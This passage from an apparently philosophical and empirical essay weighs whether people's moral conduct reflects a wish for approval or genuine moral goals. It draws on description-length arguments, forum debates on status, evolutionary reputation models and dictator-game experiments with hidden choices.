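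Changing norms can make the pointer shorter than the list even for one person. Naming which of the 20 norms has changed takes a little over 4 bits and naming its replacement takes 5, so each change adds about 9 bits to the list. After six changes, the list takes about 156 bits. This supports the approval theory only if the person's conduct changed along with the neighbors' norms. If Jordan still condemns something the neighbors now accept, the pointer fails to predict Jordan's conduct, while the old list still does.

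A goal's score also depends on *g*, the skill it accounts for. In the case with seven shared norms, the pointer is 535 bits shorter than the ten lists, but the lists would still score higher if they accounted for more than 535 extra bits of skill, or about 54 per person. Under a coin-toss prior, each person could supply that by following the norms in about 54 yes-or-no choices where doing so brought no approval.

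### What a definition of approval has to settle

The 150 bits for the pointer are a guess, and "what the people around me approve of" leaves a lot undefined.

The definition has to specify whose approval counts. Jordan's parents, colleagues and neighbors may disagree about a gift, and Jordan may care about some of them more than others. If there are ten such groups and each weight takes 4 bits, the weights add 40 bits per person. They differ from person to person, so a pointer that ten people share can't include them. Ten sets of weights add 400 bits and bring the pointer's total to 550, not far below the 685 bits for the overlapping lists.

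The behavior that approval-seeking predicts also depends on when the person wants approval. An employee who exposes fraud may lose every friend at work this year and be considered a hero in ten years. Someone who wants approval now would stay silent, while someone who wants it over a lifetime might expose the fraud.

The approval might also be feigned. Jordan could hire people to applaud, and a system that defined approval by outward signs such as smiles and kind words would count the applause. Most people who want approval want others to mean it, so the program has to refer to what observers feel, which is harder to specify than their facial expressions.

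Finally, observers can sincerely approve of a cheat they believe to be honest. If Jordan's goal counts that approval, Jordan has a reason to cheat whenever discovery is unlikely. If it counts only the approval people would give if they knew everything, Jordan has to behave well in secret too. This second goal predicts almost the same conduct as the moral goal, but it is no longer the approval-only goal, which concerns the approval of actual observers.

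Status is no easier to define. In *The many faces of status* (2010), the blogger Morendil cites the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between wealth, prestige, and the power to get one's way against opposition. A despised millionaire has a lot of wealth but little prestige. Researchers also disagree about how groups award rank. Cheng and colleagues found that prestige and dominance both brought influence, but *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) reports little support for models with two such routes and more support for theories based on competence. A goal of gaining rank doesn't have to list what earns rank, but it has to define rank, and if it includes several kinds, it needs a weight for each.

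### Moral goals can be short too

The pointer argument compares a pointer to approval with a list of norms, but a moral goal doesn't have to be a list.

One short rule is "do what people here think is right". *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the theory that the human mind has a norm system, a set of mechanisms for learning local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. Someone with such a system would learn to take revenge in one society and to forgive in another, just as an approval seeker would, but might also obey the local rule when alone. The pointers to norms and to approval should be about equally long, since both refer to what other people think. The pointer to norms may even be shorter, because it doesn't have to track who has found out what Jordan did.

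However, this rule is not quite the same as the moral goal. If Jordan's neighbors came to admire cruelty, a person who followed the rule would become cruel. People who say they value fairness don't usually mean that they value it only while their neighbors do.

"Do what helps others" is closer to what many people profess. It needs no list either, because it refers to the needs of whoever is present, whether for food or company. But it leaves some questions open, such as who counts as "others" and whether helping people means giving them what they want or what is good for them. Answering those questions adds bits to the goal's description, as it does for approval.

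Curry and colleagues reduce morality to a single question: "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" They use this question to settle conflicts between norms, arguing that loyalty among bank robbers is bad because it damages wider cooperation, while disobeying a boss to report a crime is right because it protects wider cooperation. But their idea of cooperation comes from game theory and covers seven kinds of problem, so a program that could answer the question would be much longer than the question itself. Their theory also concerns which acts people call good, and people may do those acts for other reasons.

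In the ten-society example, approval takes far fewer bits to describe because it is compared with the longest version of the moral goal. Compared with a short moral rule, it might take a few dozen bits more or fewer.

### How the language of description changes the result

The example's 5 bits per norm assume that the language has a separate list of predefined norms, such as "keep promises", for each society, with at most 32 norms per list because 5 bits can distinguish only 32 items. A single list for ten societies with no norms in common would need at least 200 entries, and naming each norm would take nearly 8 bits. The 150-bit pointer assumes that the same language has no predefined term for approval. If approval were also on a society's list, pointing to it would take about 5 bits, fewer than naming all the norms, even for one person in one society. If the language had no lists at all,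 defining 20 norms from scratch could take thousands of bits.

A system that described the world only in terms of physics would have to define a person, a belief and an attitude before it could refer to approval. A norm such as "don't take what someone else is holding" refers to people and objects but not attitudes, so at least some norms would have shorter descriptions than approval in such a system. A system that already predicts how people think and feel could refer to an attitude in far fewer bits. That would make the approval-only goal much shorter to describe, but it would shorten "do what helps others" by nearly as much, because helping people also depends on what they want and feel.

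Kosoy's system would be partway between these two. It would have identified human minds among the programs that the world is running, but it would still have to find which part of a mind's activity is approval. A system that learned its concepts from human writing would have short words for approval, fairness and honesty, so their length would give it little reason to prefer one over the others.

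### One concept of status or several desires

Finding a compact pointer to status in the human brain would be better evidence for the approval theory than any made-up bit count. Eli Tyre argued for something close to this in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people interested in AI safety write.

Natural selection favors genes that leave many copies of themselves, yet people use contraception and mostly don't plan their lives around spreading their genes. Tyre observed that many people do plan their lives around status, sometimes through decades-long careers that had no counterpart when humans evolved. The signs of status, such as money, technical skill or military success, vary between cultures, but people recognize the local ones and pursue them. Tyre concluded that human brains reliably learn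 a concept of status and connect it to their planning. A footnote adds a biological version of the simplicity argument, that a concept of status may have been easier to build into humans than a concept of genetic success.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of social behavior, disagreed in the comments. Suppose Bob wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch, and at dinner dreams of being a movie star. An observer can call both status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. Byrnes thinks that one part of the brain imagines each future and another part marks it as desirable, and that neither step requires a concept that covers both futures. Tyre granted that a collection of narrower adaptations was the default hypothesis, but replied that people seek prestige in so many forms that a shared concept seems likely. Byrnes answered with a caveman called Oog, who plans carefully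 to get meat on some days and vegetables on others. Oog might regard these as two unrelated activities, as different as eating and dancing are to us, and still feed himself well.

Byrnes called status-seeking a "mish-mosh" of different things, and thought one of the most important was that people find it rewarding to believe others like them (a later section covers Byrnes's theory of how this works). In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), Byrnes proposes one innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, but no overarching drive for status.

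Oog shows that systematic planning doesn't prove there is a single concept behind it. But Kosoy's formula compares goals with conduct, so it can apply even if the concept doesn't exist in Bob's brain. "Gain status" could score best for Bob simply because it is the shortest goal that covers both ambitions. A system that recorded this as his goal might then make mistakes in new situations. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them. A person who wants to feel liked might spend every evening with one, though it does nothing for their rank among other people. A system that had recorded the person's goal as status would not predict this.

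Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim to the idea that evolution can turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal. Tyre contrasted status with sexual attraction, which responds to particular physical features and doesn't disappear when a man learns that a woman is infertile. Tyre could find no similar list of sights and sounds for status, since people seek prestige even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Byrnes replied that the desire probably starts with face-to-face encounters and spreads to similar situations, including online ones. Since both accounts can explain why people seek prestige on forums, this behavior isn't evidence for one over the other.

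Two other comments are more relevant to description length. One commenter said that nobody had specified the "status" target well enough to check whether people's motives aim at it. Without that specification, nobody can estimate its length either, so any figure, including the 150 bits for approval, is guesswork. Another commenter largely agreed with Tyre but thought that people formed the concept of "human status" by observing what humans happen to seek. This commenter had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but did not start wanting to be groomed as a result. A definition of rank that covered all animals might be short, but it would describe human desires badly. An accurate definition would have to include details of human psychology, which would make it longer.

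### Whether status can explain any act after the fact

A vague concept is also easy to confirm. One commenter under Tyre's post pointed out that genetic success has an exact definition, so anyone can see when people fail to pursue it. Status has no such definition, so almost anything can count as an example. The commenter mentioned players who put huge effort into improving their video game characters and fans who feel connected to Taylor Swift or LeBron James, though they get little real-world benefit from it. The commenter who raised grooming replied that these activities do bring "human status", the kind that people actually want. This reply makes the problem worse, because it stretches the definition to fit whatever people do.

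Another commenter asked how the theory would predict whether a man spends an evening with friends or works late, since it could explain the first as improving his standing among his friends and the second as seeking a promotion. *The futility of status and signalling*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Ape in the coat, makes the same complaint about luxury goods. Buying them can be explained as showing off status, and not buying them as showing that one has no need to. The post compares such explanations to phlogiston, a substance that early chemists used to explain fire and could adapt to almost any result.

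Someone answered the question about the man's evening by saying that status still narrows the possibilities, because few of the things a person could do would raise it. Razied, a commenter under Ape in the coat's post, made a similar point by calling status "low-entropy", meaning that a person has little of it in most possible worlds and has to work to get it.

This is close to what the skill measure *g* captures. Suppose the man could spend the evening in 16 ways and four of them would raise his status. The theory doesn't predict whether he will choose his friends or his work, but it rules out the other 12 ways. If he does one of the four, the theory scores 2 bits, because a random choice would be one of those four only a quarter of the time. If the theorist stretches the definition of status until all 16 raise it equally, *g* falls to zero.

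Explanations invented after the fact do no better. Suppose a theorist decides, separately for each person, whether that person seeks status through luxury or plainness. Recording the decision takes 1 bit, and it accounts for 1 bit of behavior, whether the person bought the expensive watch, so the theory gains nothing. But if a person with a cheap watch also drives an old car and leaves a title off their business card, the same 1-bit decision accounts for three choices. Deliberate plainness can therefore be a good explanation if it predicts something besides the act that prompted it.

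The approval theory rules out most acts, but that gives it no advantage over the moral theory. Most of the acts that would lower the man's status, such as insulting his friends or stealing from his employer, are also wrong, so a theory that he wants to be a good friend and a reliable colleague rules them out just as well.

Ape in the coat later separated two claims that people often confuse. The "boring" claim is that status is one motive among several and matters more to some people than to others. The "exciting" claim is that all human behavior is status-seeking. Ape in the coat accepted that the boring claim makes predictions and objected only to the exciting one.

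Razied predicted that a person who seeks status will be annoyed if a manager presents their idea in a meeting without crediting them, and will mention their own achievements from time to time. Indifference to missing credit is evidence that someone is not seeking status, but Razied was too confident in thinking it would show this with high certainty, since some people hide their annoyance and others seek status elsewhere. The approval-only goal leads to similar predictions about moral conduct. If Jordan organizes a relief fund and a colleague takes the credit, Jordan should lose interest in the fund unless it can still bring approval.

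## Models in which reputation rewards moral behavior

Good deeds take time or money or involve risk, so people who did them only for approval would fare badly unless approval brought them something in return. Biologists and economists have built mathematical models of when it does. Most of these models address how moral conduct could have evolved rather than what motivates people now. They are still relevant to present motives, because the agents in some models want a good image, while those in others care about their partners or simply follow a rule.

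### Help that someone else repays

If Jordan lends a neighbor a ladder and the neighbor later lends Jordan a drill, biologists call the exchange direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, someone else who has heard about the ladder lends Jordan the drill. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when indirect reciprocity can last.

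In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulation, each player had an image score that started at 0, rose by 1 when the player helped someone and fell by 1 when the player refused. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by *c* and increased the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. Each player followed the rule "help anyone whose score is at least *k*", so a player with a very low *k* helped everyone and a player with a very high *k* helped nobody. The program drew 125 random pairs per generation from 100 players, who almost never met the same partner twice, and gave each player offspring in proportion to their total payoff. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, after 166 generations every player had a *k* of 0, meaning that they would help anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

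A simplified version of the model yields an exact condition. In this version, a player's image is good if they helped at their last opportunity and bad if they refused. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a possible donor or a possible recipient. Players know the image of a fraction *q* of the population, and they help everyone except those they know to have a bad image.

Suppose one player refuses to help. This saves *c*, but until the player's next turn as a donor, anyone who knows about the refusal will refuse in return. In a long game, a player is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as a donor. The refusal therefore costs the player *b* with probability *q*, or *qb* on average, and helping pays only if *qb* is greater than *c*:

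*q* > *c*/*b*

If a favor costs the giver 10 cents and is worth a dollar to the recipient, reputation can sustain such favors as long as people know the images of more than a tenth of the others. People need to know more images when games are short, because the average number of rounds must exceed (*qb* + *c*)/(*qb* − *c*), where *q* is the fraction of images people know, *b* is the benefit of a favor, and *c* is its cost. In this example, the average must exceed about 1.2 rounds if people know everyone's image, 3 rounds if they know a fifth of the images, and 21 rounds if they know 11%.

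Such knowledge is harder to get in large groups. When about ten random onlookers saw each act, cooperative rules made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that language helped people overcome this limit, since they can learn about an act by talking to someone who saw it.

Some of the simulated players also considered their own scores. When players stopped helping once their score was high enough, much as an approval seeker might, help still occurred in 55% of interactions. But when players looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's, help occurred in fewer than 0.1% of interactions, because a good score no longer led others to treat a player better.

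In this model, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, because the score doesn't record why anyone refused. Someone who wanted only a high score would help the cheat, so a reputation system this crude relies on people who will accept a worse image in order to treat others as they deserve. Real observers often make allowances for a justified refusal, which reduces the problem but requires them to know much more about each case.

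When the simulation included random mutations, players who helped everyone also undermined cooperation. While nobody was cheating, they did as well as more discriminating players and spread among them by chance. Cheats then returned to exploit them, and cooperation collapsed until discriminating players took over again.

### Signals of quality and the choice of partners

Generosity can also signal qualities other than kindness. In the formal model of costly signaling by Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), people benefit their group because doing so proves their quality as mates, allies or competitors. In their earlier working paper, *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (2000), the players do not interact repeatedly and would contribute nothing if the signal brought them no advantage.

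Suppose providing a feast takes 3 units of effort for a skilled hunter but 8 for a poor one, who needs many extra days at sea. Anyone the guests consider skilled gains alliances worth 5 units of effort. A skilled hunter gains 2 units by giving a feast and a poor hunter would lose 3, so only skilled hunters give feasts, and guests can treat a feast as a reliable sign of skill. Turtle hunters in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, seem to fit this pattern. They supply meat for feasts that attract large audiences, and the guests don't have to give them anything in return.

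The hunter in this example doesn't have to be kind. An equally difficult feat that fed nobody would show the same skill, though fewer people might watch. Costly signaling therefore explains lavish public gifts better than it explains ordinary decency, such as returning a borrowed book, which anyone can do.

Ordinary fairness is easier to explain if people can choose whom to work with. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human fairness evolved because people competed to be chosen as partners. Suppose two equally capable foragers gather ten baskets of food together, and each could easily find another partner just as good. A forager who offers three baskets loses the partner, and one who offers seven keeps only three when another partner would have accepted five. An equal split is the only offer that keeps the partner without giving away more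 food than necessary.

This reasoning explains fairness but not Jordan's $100 gift to a restaurant. In his reply, *Competitive morality*, Roberts (2013) argues that mutual benefit "takes us only so far" and that people also compete to look like desirable partners. If the best partners are scarce, giving more than a fair share can be a good investment.

Competition for partners does not determine people's motives, because a person can be a good partner in at least two ways. They could constantly calculate how each act will affect their reputation, or they could care about fairness and gain a good reputation as a result.

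### When caring does better than calculating

Someone who is fair only when it benefits them has to judge each time whether it will, and some of those judgments will be wrong. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated agents with this problem in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the main examples, half of the pairs met only once and half met repeatedly.

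No agent could be sure whether it would meet its partner again. Each received an unreliable clue and formed the most accurate belief the clue allowed. In the first generation, agents cooperated if they believed they would meet again and defected if they believed they would not. The probability of cooperating in a meeting that an agent believed was one-off could then evolve over 10,000 generations.

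An agent who believed a meeting was a one-off had a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the meetings they believed were one-offs when repeated meetings lasted an average of 5 rounds, and in 96% when the average was 10. When better clues reduced the chance of error to 7%, agents still cooperated in 47% of supposed one-offs if repeated meetings averaged 10 rounds.

A rough calculation explains the result. Suppose, as in these runs, that cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and that the partner cooperates at first and then copies the agent's last move. In a one-off interaction, the agent earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so cooperating loses 1. Over ten rounds, the agent earns 20 by cooperating but only 3 by defecting, because the partner stops cooperating after the first round, so cooperating gains 17. With a 16% chance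 of ten rounds, the expected gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9. An agent that defected because it accurately believed the interaction was probably a one-off would miss this gain.

Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always defected if they believed a meeting was a one-off, but the amount of evidence they needed to form that belief could evolve. The agents evolved to need very strong evidence, so they cooperated in about 60% of true one-offs and defected in only 1% of repeated meetings.

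An outsider could easily confuse the two kinds of agent, but they resemble very different people. One helps a stranger while fully believing that they will never meet again, and the other helps because of a lingering sense that they might. Selection for profitable cooperation could have produced either kind, or some of both. Only the person who expects no return might have the moral goal, and the simulation can't confirm it because it specifies how often an agent cooperates but not why.

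One plausible reason people cooperate with a stranger is that they care about the stranger, which would lead them to cooperate even when they expected to gain nothing. Delton and colleagues conclude that generosity may be "a bedrock feature of human nature" rather than disguised selfish calculation.

Their model contains no gossip, since only the partner reacts to a defection. They expect that damage to a wider reputation would strengthen the effect, and suggest that the same reasoning applies to secrecy, because nobody can be certain of going unobserved. Suppose Jordan finds a wallet containing $50 and is 95% sure that nobody saw. If the neighbors found out that Jordan had kept it, their loss of trust would cost Jordan $2,000. The expected loss from keeping the wallet is therefore $100, twice what it contains. Someone who kept it because they treated 95% as certainty would do worse on average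 than someone who returned it because they wanted the owner to have it back.

The result depends heavily on how much an agent loses by defecting early. The agents could either reciprocate or defect for the whole relationship. If they had been able to defect once, apologize and then cooperate with a forgiving partner, they would have lost much less by mistaking a long relationship for a one-off, and generosity in supposed one-offs would probably have evolved less often.

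Another disadvantage of calculating is that other people can notice it. A friend who asks how many boxes there are before agreeing to help with a move will probably help only if there are few. A friend who says yes without asking is more useful, because they will also help when there is a lot to carry. The psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and could check the exact cost first. Another participant then decided how much to trust them with money.

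More people helped without checking the cost when the other participant would learn whether they had checked. A second experiment, which measured how long people spent considering the cost, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that people cooperate without calculating partly for the sake of their reputation. But those who did so were also more trustworthy when they received the money, so their behavior was a real sign of trustworthiness. If observers can tell who calculates, the easiest way to earn their trust may be to stop calculating. A person who cares about others also has less reason to calculate in the first place.

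### How payment can spoil a good deed

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Bénabou and Tirole present a model centered on observers' doubts about motives. They wanted to explain why paying people to do good sometimes makes them do less of it. In one study they cite, schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money when they received performance incentives.

A person in the model chooses an amount of help, *a*, and has three motives for giving it:

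- Intrinsic concern, *v*, is how much the person values each unit of help for its own sake.
- Payment is *y* for each unit of help, and *m* is how much the person values money.
- Image is the observers' best estimate of the person's *v*, multiplied by μ, which measures how much the person cares about that estimate and how visible the act is.

Helping also takes effort, which costs *ka*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The person's total payoff is

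*va* + *mya* − *ka*²/2 + μ × (the observers' estimate of *v*).

In the full model, people may also want to avoid looking greedy, but payment can backfire even without that.

The person adds help until the cost of one more unit, *ka*, equals everything that the unit brings. Observers can see how much the person helps and can work backward to the sum *v* + *my*, but not to its separate parts. If there is no payment, the sum is simply *v*, and the act reveals exactly how much the person cares. If there is payment, a large amount of help could come from someone who cares a lot or from someone who likes money. Observers therefore attribute only a fraction ρ of any extra help to concern:

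ρ = 1/(1 + θ²*y*²)

Here θ is how much people vary in their love of money, relative to how much they vary in concern. (The formula assumes that both traits follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other.) One more unit of help raises the observers' estimate of *v* by ρ*k*, so the person sets *ka* equal to *v* + *my* + μρ*k*. Dividing by *k* and averaging over the population gives

average help = (average *v* + *y* × average *m*)/*k* + μρ.

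Raising *y* increases the first term, because people like money, but reduces the second by lowering ρ. The table uses numbers from one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, with *k* = 1, an average *v* of 4, an average *m* of 3, θ = 0.2 and μ = 44.

| Payment *y* | Help due to concern and money | Help due to image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
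| 5 | 19 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 43 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

A payment of 1 raises total help slightly, but larger payments soon reduce it. A payment of 7 produces less help than no payment, and the total doesn't return to its unpaid level until the payment reaches about 13. If people in this model didn't care about their image (μ = 0), help would rise steadily with payment.

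Bénabou and Tirole compare this prediction with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. When offered about $7, 30% of women and 37% of men agreed, though the change for men was not statistically significant. When participants could give the money to a cancer charity instead, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed. The model fits these results if women care more than men about seeming compassionate. If women just had more intrinsic concern, payment would not have discouraged them. The fit is impressive, but the experiment needs repeating because it had an average of only about 40 people for each combination of sex and payment condition.

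Even a firm result of this kind would not show that people want approval, because, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, the same equations describe someone who later forgets why they acted and judges their own character by what they did. If a woman gave blood to confirm that she was compassionate, payment would make the donation weaker evidence of her compassion, even if nobody else learned of it.

Praise has a similar limit. When people differ in how much they care about their image, observers discount a conspicuous good deed as a possible bid for attention. At high visibility, the total incentive from image grows with the cube root of visibility, so making an act eight times as visible only doubles the incentive.

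This is a problem for the view that everyone has the approval-only goal. In the model, a good deed improves a person's image only because people differ in intrinsic concern and the deed is evidence of it. If nobody cared about others, and everyone knew this, observers could learn nothing about a donor's concern from a gift. They might still admire the donor's wealth or skill, as the guests admire the hunter, or they might wrongly believe that some people care. But if observers are reasonably accurate, people can win approval for kindness only if some people do care about others.

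In the model, identical populations can also behave in opposite ways. Suppose two towns have the same mix of people, with intrinsic concern ranging from 0 to 1 and averaging two-thirds, because higher values are more common. Everyone's image concern is 6, and giving costs 3.5. In a town where everyone gives, anyone who refused would look like a person with no concern. Their image would fall by two-thirds, a loss worth 6 × 2/3 = 4, so even the least caring person gives. In a town where nobody gives, a lone donor would look like the most caring person there, with a concern of 1. Their image would rise by a third, which is worth 2. Even if their concern really was 1, their total benefit would be 3, which is less than 3.5, so nobody gives. Both situations are stable, and an observer comparing donations could easily conclude that the people in one town were generous and those in the other were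 selfish.

(A later section covers a related model by Andreoni and Bernheim, in which people want others to think them fair.)

### Moral preferences that survive selection

Bénabou and Tirole take people's motives as given in their model. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, ask which moral motives would survive natural selection. They start from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which traces moral judgments to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

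In their model, randomly paired players play games in which each can cooperate or defect. The outcomes determine the players' fitness, or reproductive success, but each player tries to maximize fitness plus a moral bonus for certain outcomes. A player with the care principle, for example, gets the bonus for whichever outcome leaves the other player best off. A moral preference is stable if small numbers of newcomers with any other preference can't achieve higher fitness.

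Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. For a morality to be stable, the bonus it adds for cooperating with a cooperator must be exactly 2. Players will defect against one another if the bonus is any smaller, and if it is larger they will keep cooperating with newcomers who sometimes defect, and the newcomers will exploit them. Avataneo and colleagues prove more generally that in any game where a stable morality makes people better off than selfish play would, it can't override all other considerations.

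The players who survive in this model care about both their own interests and moral ends, but have no desire for others' approval. Reputation matters only because players can see one another's preferences before they play, which lets them cooperate with people who share their morality and defend themselves against everyone else.

The model therefore depends on how well people can judge one another's preferences. Avataneo and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which strangers who had talked for 10 or 30 minutes predicted each other's choices in a one-off prisoner's dilemma substantially better than strangers who had not talked, though still far from perfectly. In one version of the model with slightly imperfect knowledge, no preference is stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In earlier models, if preferences are completely hidden and people meet at random, selection removes any preference that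 departs from maximizing one's own fitness.

Moral preferences can survive even when others can't see them, if similar people tend to meet. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that selection then favors people who put some weight on doing what would be best if both players did it. Critics have since found that this result fails if the tendency to meet similar people can also evolve.

Different moral principles can also produce the same behavior. In one of the games that Avataneo and colleagues analyze, the bonuses for care and sanctity apply to the same outcomes. They define sanctity as doing what would be best if both players did it, whatever the other player does. An observer who watched only that game couldn't tell the two principles apart. However, any two of the five principles lead to different behavior in at least one game, so watching people in enough different situations could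 help show which principle they follow.

### Condemnation, and what the models leave open

Most of these models explain why people help, share and cooperate. In *The evolved functions of morality*, Kurzban argues that such explanations miss the central feature of morality, that people judge acts to be wrong and want those who commit them to suffer. People condemn harmless acts as well as harmful ones. They also often accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing one person in front of it to save five. Kurzban thinks a mind designed for cooperation would care only about the result.

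As an alternative, he offers a theory he developed with Peter DeScioli. When two people in a group quarrel, bystanders are safest on the larger side. If everyone sides with their friends, the group may split into equal camps and fight a long and damaging conflict. If everyone sides against whoever broke a known rule, the bystanders all end up on the same side. Almost any rule would work, which could explain why societies have banned things like lending money at interest or showing one's hair.

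The objection is a good reason not to treat models of helping as complete theories of morality. Kurzban's point about consequences is weaker, because a habit can evolve for its average results even if people who have it ignore the results of a particular act. In simulations by Delton and colleagues, agents cooperate even when they correctly believe that they won't meet again and that cooperating will leave them worse off. The side-taking theory also doesn't imply that people condemn others to win approval. Someone whose ancestors benefited from joining the majority might sincerely believe that the accused did wrong.

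Models can show that reputation can sustain moral conduct, but they can't identify people's motives, because the modeler chooses what the agents want or lets only certain features evolve. Nowak and Sigmund's players follow rules and have no desires, Bénabou and Tirole's want a good image among other things, and Avataneo and colleagues' have moral preferences but don't care about their image. Cooperation can flourish in all three populations, so all three models are consistent with people often helping one another in public. Truly secret acts could help separate the motives, but if people resemble Delton and colleagues' hard-to-convince agents, some may keep helping in an experiment that promises anonymity because they don't quite believe the promise.

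## Laboratory experiments that add or remove observers

In a standard dictator game, the dictator and the recipient never learn each other's identity, so a dictator who gives money away can't expect thanks or a favor in return. Many give anyway. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) is a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments, covering 41,433 decisions according to *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller). Dictators gave away about 28% of their money on average, and 17% gave half.

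Some of this generosity depends on how researchers set up the game. In some experiments half of the participants are dictators, while in others everyone decides as a dictator and the researchers pay out only half of the decisions. Grech et al. re-examined Engel's data and found that giving differs between the two designs. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found that dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. Neither change affects who is watching, so dictators seem to respond partly to what they think they are supposed to do.

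In the usual anonymous design, the experimenter still knows what each dictator gave, so a dictator could be giving to win the experimenter's approval.

### Hiding the gift from the experimenter

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1994, closed this gap with a double-blind procedure. Neither the recipient nor the experimenter can find out what a particular dictator did. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators in earlier experiments had worried about looking greedy, or had hoped that the experimenter would invite them back. Their procedure works like this:

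1. Fifteen people gather in room A and 14 in room B, and each receives $5 for coming. One person in room A becomes the monitor, who earns another $10 and handles the envelopes in place of the experimenter.
2. The monitor has 14 unmarked envelopes. Twelve contain ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contain 20 blank slips and no money.
3. The other 14 people in room A each take an envelope to the back of the room and open it inside a large cardboard box. They pocket ten items and leave ten. Someone who wants to give $2 leaves two bills and eight slips, so every envelope feels equally thick.
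4. They seal their envelopes, drop them into a box with the others and leave.
5. The monitor carries the box to room B, opens the envelopes, writes down what each contains without any names, and hands the contents to the recipients.

The two envelopes without money protect the dictators further, because a recipient who finds only paper can't tell whether the dictator kept everything or had nothing to give.

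Of the 36 dictators who had money, two-thirds left nothing, and 84% left $1 or less. Four left $3 or more, including two who left half and one who left $9. In an earlier experiment without this secrecy, about 20% of dictators gave at least $4 out of $10. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share in these games mainly out of "a social concern for what others may think", and predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare outside the laboratory too.

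The drop is large, but a third of the dictators still gave something, whereas the approval-only goal predicts that nobody will under these conditions. Economists later found a similar result in another version of the game. In a 1996 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, dictators with complete anonymity still shared money in about 40% of cases (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002, *Hardnose the Dictator*).

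Secrecy also may not have caused the whole drop. The boxes, blank slips and monitor drew attention to the possibility of keeping the money, and participants may have concluded that the experimenter expected them to keep it. Two of the envelopes also contained no money, so some recipients would get nothing however generous the dictators were.

Another of Hoffman and colleagues' treatments shows how much such hints can matter. Participants took a quiz on current events, and the highest scorers earned the role of seller. The seller set a price that the buyer had to accept, which made this a dictator game, and the experimenter could see every choice. No seller gave the buyer half, and only 4% gave $4. Over 20% gave $3 or $4, somewhat more than among the double-blind dictators, but the difference was not statistically significant. Presenting the task as a sale and the role as a reward reduced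 giving nearly as much as secrecy did.

Hoffman and colleagues knew that participants might take the talk of an earned right as a hint, and they designed the double-blind sessions partly to avoid such hints. A cleaner test would keep the boxes, slips and monitor but number the envelopes, so that the two groups differed only in whether the experimenter could trace a gift.

Hiding people's choices from the experimenter doesn't always stop most of them from giving. In an experiment reported in *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior* (Hofmeier and Strang, 2023), participants opened an envelope alone in a room they had chosen. The envelope held their €5 payment in coins and a smaller envelope, in which they could leave any amount for a children's charity. They then left without seeing the experimenter again. About 62% gave something, and 12% gave all €5.

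One likely reason for the difference is that a children's charity has a stronger claim on people than a fellow student who has just received $5 for turning up. If so, the recipient's need affected what people did in secret, which fits the moral goal and the mixed goal but not the approval-only goal. But the two experiments took place in different countries more than 25 years apart, so other differences could also have contributed.

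### How much an audience adds

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants in total, to estimate how much observation matters in general, which single experiments with a few dozen people can't establish. Each effect came from comparing a control group with people whose identity or behavior others could see, or who had some cue of being watched. The behavior ranged from sharing money in games to giving blood and voting.

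Observation increased helpful behavior by a small but statistically reliable amount, with a correlation of *r* = 0.141. This measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that observation makes no difference. If half the participants in an experiment are observed and half of all participants give, an *r* of 0.141 means that about 57% of the observed people give, compared with 43% of the unobserved people. Observation accounts for about 2% of the variation in helpful behavior.

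In this example, the unobserved group still makes three-quarters as many gifts as the observed group. The actual proportion could be higher or lower, because *r* measures the difference that observers make, not how much people give without them. A small *r* therefore can't rule out the approval-only goal by itself, since observation would also make little difference if almost nobody gave in either group. A small difference counts against that goal only when people also give a substantial amount in secret.

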